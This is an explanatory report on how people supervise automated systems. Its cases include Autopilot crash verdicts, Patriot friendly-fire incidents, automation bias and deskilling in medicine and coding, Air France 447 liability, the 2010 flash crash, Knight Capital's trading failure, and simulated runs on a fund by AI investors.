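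Juries have disagreed about who is responsible for crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Two Californian juries found in Tesla's favour in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ruled on a crash in which a driver reached for a dropped phone while Autopilot was on, and his car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. These cases can't show whether Autopilot makes driving safer overall, because that requires a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads without it.

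### Weapons that propose or choose targets

The US Patriot missile system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can operate almost automatically while its crew watches. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew, who had learned to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal had not reached them. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

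In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low rate of misidentification can produce about as many false targets as real ones. A crew that has learned to expect missiles is poorly prepared for the more likely case that the target is a friendly aircraft.

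Patriot crews had to decide before an incoming missile arrived. Software that proposes targets on the ground may instead put people under pressure by proposing so many. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted anonymous intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither account came with records of how long reviews took, so the 20-second figure is testimony about some officers' practice, not a measured average.

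The Financial Times column warns more generally that software has cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. Those times cover the whole process, so they don't show how much of it is spent on human judgement. If software finds targets faster, commanders could in principle give reviewers more time for each one.

### Measuring automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. We can't tell from accidents how common it is, because nobody counts the times a person overruled the machine and nothing happened. Measurements from medicine are better, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice on purpose and see who follows it.

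Some of the largest effects of wrong AI suggestions come from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 40 cases, 12 of which came with a wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were affected less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

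Other studies report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, found that pathologists made such switches in only 0.2% of observations.

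Much of the gap comes from what the researchers divide by. A reader can only be misled when the machine is wrong, so the overall rate of harm is:

*share of cases where the person is right and the machine wrong × share of those in which the person gives way*

A good machine is seldom wrong when the person is right, so the overall rate of people wrongly giving way to it can look tiny even if they nearly always give way in those cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 736 questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited its sources. In 48 answers (6.5%) the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of those (35%), or 2.3% of all answers. Someone deciding whether to introduce the assistant needs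 the 2.3% figure, but someone relying on physicians to catch its mistakes needs the 35%.

With the assistant's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the assistant's citations, which should have helped physicians check its answers, also helped to mislead them. Physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the assistant's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the more persuasive wrong answers may simply have come with more convincing citations.

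Explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so the human check may add less than hoped in such cases.

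Some of this deference also occurs when people think the advice comes from a human. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. But an AI's mistakes can reach thousands of hospitals at once, unlike those of one colleague.

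### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, people tend to blame the supervisor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human similarly absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, even if that person had little real control, and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 was one of her examples.

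The Tempe crash partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and doing too little about complacency among its operators. She was responsible for watching the road, and looking at a phone was a serious lapse. Elish's idea explains why a court that looks only at the last person able to prevent a crash will miss the people who designed the job, though it doesn't settle how much blame that last person deserves.

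Courts can look beyond the pilots when assigning blame. On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. It found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Both companies had blamed pilot error. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. According to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026), prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents. The BEA's account had put more weight on how the crew handled the aircraft.

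The verdict came almost 17 years after the crash, and each company was fined only €225,000, the legal maximum. The verdict isn't final. Airbus said in a statement the same day, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that it would appeal to France's highest court.

Blaming the supervisor can also reduce how much companies spend on safety, because the firm then bears less of the cost of mistakes. The Miami jury, however, split responsibility between the driver and Tesla, which gives the manufacturer a reason to design for drivers whose attention wanders.

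### Why flying became safer anyway

Flying became far safer as automation spread, which is surprising if reliable machines are so difficult to supervise. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, so the risk fell by a factor of about 39.

Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this record. If an autopilot fails once in every 1,000 flights and pilots handle 95% of its failures, there are 50 unhandled failures per million flights. A better autopilot might fail only once in 100,000 flights, but take pilots by surprise so that they handle only half of its failures. There would then be five unhandled failures per million flights. Flying would be ten times safer by this measure, even though pilots would be ten times more likely to mishandle a failure when one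 occurred.

A small improvement in the machine can instead increase unhandled failures. If the new autopilot failed half as often as the old one but pilots handled only 80% of its failures, unhandled failures would double from 50 to 100 per million. Machines are dangerous when they are reliable enough for people to relax but still need people to handle their failures. Partly automated cars may well fit this description.

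It is hard to establish how much of the improvement in flight safety came from automation. Jet accident rates fell steeply in the 1960s, well before digital flight decks arrived in the early 1980s. Engines became more reliable, radar and weather forecasts improved, and airlines taught crews to question the captain. Some of the most valuable electronics detect high ground or other aircraft and warn the pilots, but leave control to them.

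The best evidence that automation itself made flying safer comes from Airbus's accident statistics. Aircraft whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits have had fewer loss-of-control accidents per flight than the generation before them. However, Airbus sells these aircraft, and they are also newer in other ways. Nobody has separated these causes by testing the same aircraft, routes and crews with less automation. Automation seems to have contributed substantially, but the figures aren't enough to put a percentage on its contribution.

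Accident investigations also did much to make flying safer. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations after flight 447, addressed to authorities in several countries. Airlines can act on such lessons because they employ a limited number of professional pilots, whom they can retrain in simulators and encourage to fly by hand. An ordinary driver who buys a partly automated car has no co-pilot or simulator training, and may have only a few seconds to take over.

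## Loss of the skills needed to take over

Someone who takes over from a machine needs the skill to do its work, and Bainbridge expected that skill to fade without practice. Researchers have since looked for this effect among doctors, pilots, accountants, programmers and schoolchildren. People can lose a skill they once had (*deskilling*). They may also never learn it because a machine did the work from their first day (*never-skilling*), or learn it wrongly (*mis-skilling*), like a trainee doctor who learns to look for the marks a program draws on a screen instead of for the disease. These problems need different remedies, because a refresher course won't help people who never learned the skill.

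### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Some hospitals now use AI software that marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026),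 a review of AI and clinical reasoning. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

The fall was probably not just chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Any extra growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, though there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

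The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The extra work may have left doctors more tired or hurried, and the study didn't report how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The patients also differed, but the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, and that difference would tend to raise the detection rate.

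Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised that detection dropped most in the centres that started with the highest rates. Centres whose rates are high in one quarter partly through luck tend to have lower rates in the next anyway.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits had changed instead. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when the software was on. One possible explanation for the change in habits is that doctors get used to waiting for the software's marks and then search less actively on days without it.

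A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
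|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse after the period with AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

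Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. However, the Norwegian doctors gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

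A third study makes the explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years as they alternated between procedures with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors had. They report in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that detection without AI did not decline, and that the doctors who detected the most kept their improvement. So alternating doesn't always make doctors worse, though three years of extra practice could again have hidden some loss. Budzyń and colleagues call their Polish study "hypothesis-generating", and its result is a reason to run a proper trial.

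### Pilots and accountants

Studies of pilots suggest that recent practice matters more than long experience. In an experiment Haslbeck and Hoermann reported in 2016, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent flying practice predicted their precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The researchers couldn't assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

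Pilots may also lose some skills faster than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. A pilot who seems competent at the controls may therefore still struggle to work out what has gone wrong, as the crew of flight 447 did.

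For seven years, accountants at a Finnish firm used software that calculated how much value clients' buildings and machines lost each year. This calculation is difficult in Finland because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the firm then dropped the software to simplify its computer systems. The replacement left much of the work to the accountants, who discovered only then that they no longer knew how to do it.

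The team's earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), describes both deskilling and never-skilling in the same office. One accountant had forgotten how to do the calculations by hand, and another had started after the software arrived and never learned. Neither could tell the people setting up the new system everything it needed to do, because the old system had completed some steps without the accountants' knowledge. The firm left out what somebody had called a "luxury feature", which was in fact a necessary step in allocating depreciation, and nobody noticed for about a year.

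The old program had a help function that explained its reasoning, but the accountants rarely opened it. They also got little out of training on changes in tax law, because they knew the software would handle the changes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who rely on software pay less attention to the task, lose skill and then rely on the software even more.

The accountants relearned the work by copying the old program's reports into spreadsheets, checking new calculations against old ones and writing manuals. They also bought advice from the company that had made the old program. This case study covers one firm and depends mainly on the memories of a few employees whose skills nobody had tested beforehand, but it shows how a loss of skill can stay hidden while the software works.

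### Learning with AI

Researchers can randomly assign AI to people who are still learning, which gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two tasks that required a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

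The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it 67%. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

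Enforcing the ban on AI was difficult. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. These recordings also showed how engineers in the AI group had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
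| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn if they ask it to help them understand. But the groups are tiny. The engineers also chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners. And because they took the quiz straight after the task, it can't show what anyone will remember a year later, as Anthropic acknowledges.

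The assistant in that trial answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents edit the files themselves, which leaves the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets of code. Students with the agent built better games but understood their code much less well. Novices with an agent produced code as accurate as the experts', so a teacher or employer couldn't have told from the work who understood it.

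The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse. The adjustment is questionable because students who had built an equally good game with only the chatbot were probably stronger programmers, in ways the short background quiz may have missed.

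An experiment in high schools found a similar gap between work done with AI and work done without it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared ordinary mathematics practice with two AI tools, among nearly 1,000 students. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, summarises the results:

| Tool | Practice scores compared with no AI | Exam scores compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
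| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor that encouraged students to work through the problem | 127% higher | No significant difference |

All students took the exam without AI. The unrestricted chatbot could give them the answers, so they could do well in practice without learning the method. The guided tutor avoided that harm, but its large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam either.

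One reason may be that people who get used to instant answers give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved results at first, but people who had used it then did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

But AI can also teach people at work. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI assistant and resolved 15% more problems per hour. When the assistant went down, they appeared to keep some of this gain. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that they learned because they could see how a customer reacted to each reply and adjust the next one, whereas a student who copies an answer gets no such feedback.

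### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill may not matter if the machine does the job better, just as people with matches don't need to rub sticks together. A defender of AI in colonoscopy could accept the Polish result and still argue that patients benefit if the extra growths found with the software outnumber those doctors now miss without it.

Whether they do depends on how often the software is on. Suppose it raises detection by *g* percentage points when it is on, while detection falls by *l* points when it is off. If *a* is the share of procedures that use it, patients benefit overall when:

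*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *l*

In 44 randomised trials reviewed by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. Given the 6-point loss in Poland, the software would have to be on in more than 43% of procedures (6 ÷ 14) for the gain to outweigh the loss. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the trials' unaided groups may also have been weakened by using AI on other patients. If those doctors had lost the full 6 points, the true gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only 2 points, and the software would have to be on in more than 75% of procedures (6 ÷ 8). At Zhou's hospital, AI made no significant difference to detection, so there was no clear gain to offset a loss. These calculations combine results from different countries, so they illustrate the reasoning but can't be used to decide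 what a particular hospital should do.

They also assume that the software is either on or off, but it can be on and wrong, and then somebody has to notice. Sometimes noticing takes much less skill than doing the task. A driver who can't plan a route can still tell that the satnav has led them to the wrong street. But an accountant who doesn't know the tax rules can't tell whether a depreciation figure is right, and a programmer who never learned to find errors is poorly prepared to check an AI agent's code.

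When checking needs the same skill as the task, losing the skill also makes human review less worthwhile. In the rental-screening example, a clerk whose skill declined from catching 80% of errors to catching 40% would prevent an average loss of only $2 per review, no more than the review costs. If the company then stopped paying for reviews, the clerks would get no practice at all.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that using a skill less isn't harmful in itself. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think using a skill less becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is unavailable or misleading.

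Never-skilling may be the more serious problem in the long run, because it is harder to repair. The accountants could hire consultants who still understood the work, but if nobody in a profession learns the work by hand, it will eventually run out of such people. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI, but not whether they are learning to do it alone. We therefore can't tell from existing data whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

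### Keeping skills

The most common proposal is to make people work without the machine regularly. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in real procedures or simulations, and separately recording how well doctors perform with and without it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search the bowel systematically.

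There is little evidence that this works. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Mori as saying that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish doctors were already doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI did cause the fall, working without it that often wasn't enough to prevent the fall, and doctors may also need to be told what they missed. The pilots' results are more encouraging, since those who had practised recently flew better, but that was also a correlation.

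There is stronger support for changing what the machine provides. In a randomised experiment, the guided mathematics tutor prevented the harm that the unrestricted chatbot caused. For coding agents, Balepur and colleagues suggest discouraging lazy requests and having the agents write simpler code, because students who pasted in the task or accepted every edit understood less. Nobody has yet shown that these changes to coding agents would help, and the students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Optional explanations may not be enough, since the accountants left their help function unopened.

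Fan proposes experiments that vary whether an AI system gives answers, hints or feedback, and test what people can do without it afterward. An employer can run a simpler test by switching the software off for a day while it is still available. Before it gave up the program, the accounting firm could have used this test to find out what its staff had forgotten.

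## Trading and pricing programs that react to one another

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two booksellers on Amazon each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. He watched the prices for a few days and worked out how they were set. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until one passed $23 million. That price dropped to about $106 after somebody noticed.

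Each rule made sense on its own, and anyone who checked either program would have found it doing what its owner had asked. The first seller apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. The second, Eisen guessed, didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first if a customer ordered it.

Programs that react to one another can cause a sudden crash or keep prices high for years. A crash is visible within minutes, and many of the firms involved lose money, so they have a reason to prevent the next one. High prices are harder to notice, and they raise profits for the firms whose programs cause them.

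### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down about 4%, partly because of worries about European government debt. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

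At 2:32 pm New York time, a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally sensible, because a large order disturbs a busy market less than a quiet one. But volume also rises when firms that don't want to keep the contracts pass them to each other, which brings in no new buyers.

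High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 more than they had started with. They rarely hold that many for long, so they began to sell. Few longer-term investors were buying, so the fast traders traded largely with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the selling program sell faster.

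A simple model shows how that could get out of hand. Suppose other business accounts for *V* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times, counting the first sale. If the program sells *S* contracts this minute, its sales next minute are:

*next S* = 0.09 × (*V* + *kS*)

If *V* is 10,000 and *k* is 5, the program's sales level off at about 1,640 a minute. If *k* is 12, they grow every minute without limit, because each contract sold causes the program to sell 1.08 more. The tipping point is about 11 trades per contract. The real market was messier than this, but the program did sell unusually fast. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts earlier that year, using several programs and human traders.

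The final drop was too fast for anyone to follow. CME Group, which operates the exchange, said in an account published by the SEC that the price fell 12.75 index points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The last six points took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

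At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010) said that the pause had given traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Few people can reconsider an investment in five seconds, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other. The selling program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the price was rising.

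The pause didn't stop individual shares from falling. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check the data. That was prudent for each firm, but it removed most of the buyers at once. For some shares the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Programs sold at those prices anyway. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those just before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

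Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Others dispute how much the selling program mattered. CME Group pointed out that it accounted for less than 9% of trading while it was active. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house in London, with creating a false impression of selling pressure that day by placing huge sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The official report came out before his part was known and doesn't mention him.

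*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. This finding can be reconciled with the official account. Passing contracts along quickly does no harm when someone eventually wants them, but in a market with few buyers it produced a large volume of trades, which a badly designed selling program treated as a sign of demand.

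### Knight Capital's lost 45 minutes

Two years later a single firm, Knight Capital, caused serious disruption without any such chain of reactions. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

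In July 2012 Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. That server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the digital switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades and determined when Power Peg should stop, and had not tested Power Peg afterwards.

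When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started filling customers' orders but couldn't detect when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

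Staff had several chances to stop it. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and people didn't usually read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits that applied and couldn't stop orders. Engineers then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too.

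This was a clear operational loss of control, and people had far longer to react than the supervisor of a test car has. They could have ended it by disconnecting the system. But Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect, and a broker that disconnects by mistake lets down its customers. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

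Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The losses of August 2012 nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a rival, Getco.

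Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, so every other broker had a strong reason to learn from it. The participants in the 2010 crash had weaker reasons to change. A high-frequency trader could have held its contracts for longer, but it would have lost money by doing so alone, and the crash would probably have happened anyway.

### What circuit breakers can and cannot stop

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading automatically after a large price movement. US exchanges adopted market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. These did not trigger in the crash of May 2010 because they required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by only a little over 9%. Regulators have since lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which stops trading for 15 minutes. Within weeks of the 2010 crash, they introduced pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced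 with price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average price. The exchanges stopped accepting stub quotes, as CME Group had urged.

Circuit breakers are suited to crashes like that of May 2010, when prices fell because buyers had withdrawn, although little had changed at the companies. They do much less when bad news drives prices down. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide breaker halted US trading on four days, and on one of them, 16 March, shares still closed 12% down.

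When one market slows or pauses trading, orders can also move to other markets. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, Accenture and other shares under a rule for prices that moved too fast, but orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. CME Group found that Accenture shares reached one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini pause had ended and while E-mini prices were rising. CME had an interest in showing that its own market was not to blame, but the times of the trades are on record. A pause in one market works best if related markets pause as well.

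Some circuit breakers give investors a reason to sell at once, for fear of being unable to sell later. China introduced one in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The authorities then dropped it, evidently thinking it might have made the falls worse. Share prices were falling for other reasons too, so the episode doesn't prove that it did.

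A circuit breaker triggered by price changes may also be slow to catch a fault like Knight's. One of Knight's controls kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, and the SEC noted that it wouldn't have stopped mistaken orders while the market moved by less than 9.5%. A better safeguard would have compared the number of shares leaving the server with the number customers had ordered. When the fault occurred, US rules already required brokers to have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and found them satisfactory, but hadn't considered whether this router could malfunction.

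### A simulated run on a fund

In 2010 and 2012 the programs followed rules that people had written, but many newer ones learn their own. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model of a run to examine what might happen if such programs decided when to take money out of an investment fund. Each AI investor can redeem its shares now for a small, certain payment or stay for a larger but uncertain one. Each early redemption forces the fund to sell assets cheaply, which makes staying less attractive for the other investors.

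Some of the investors used *Q-learning*, a simple form of trial and error in which a program keeps a score for each possible action and updates it after seeing the result. Others were large language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it. The researchers also varied whether the fund's investment could default and pay nothing. The team's longer paper, *Ex Machina* (2025), reports how both types behaved when they knew how healthy the fund was:

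| Health of the fund | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, with default risk | Language models, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| Intermediate | All redeem below a cut-off and stay above it | All redeem | Some redeem and some stay |
| Strong | All stay | All redeem | All stay |

The Q-learners rushed to redeem from a fund that could have survived even if every investor had redeemed at once. The reason is the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose staying in the fund pays 2 units nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults, while redeeming always pays 1. Staying is better because it pays 1.8 on average. Suppose also that a program has learned this average and gives each new result half the weight in its score. A single default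 then cuts the score for staying to 0.9, below the 1 for redeeming, so the program starts to redeem. While it redeems, it gets no new results from staying that could correct the score. If the program rarely experiments, the score can stay too low for a very long time.

Language models avoided this trap because they worked out expected payments without first suffering defaults. They had trouble in the intermediate range, where economic theory allows two outcomes because each investor does better to stay if the others stay and to redeem if the others redeem. Identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about each other. When each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their expectations became more alike and they acted together. Anand and colleagues had a language model read the investors' written reasoning to identify these expectations, but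 that reasoning may not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

The experiment doesn't show how likely a real run is. Q-learning is much simpler than the programs trading firms use, and a firm that saw its program withdraw from a healthy fund would probably retrain it. But it does show that a run can start without a bug, a panic or a bad instruction, and that whether one starts may depend on how the investors' software learns. A regulator who knew only what each program was designed to maximise would have missed the difference.

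### When better models make the same mistakes

Disagreement between investors can be useful because their errors partly cancel. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports simulations of an artificial market in which language models replaced some of the trading programs. More capable models behaved more alike, and the paper argues that this can make the whole market riskier even though each model performs better.

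Some standard statistics explain how that is possible. If *n* traders each misjudge a share's value with a typical error of *σ*, and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the typical error of their average is:

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

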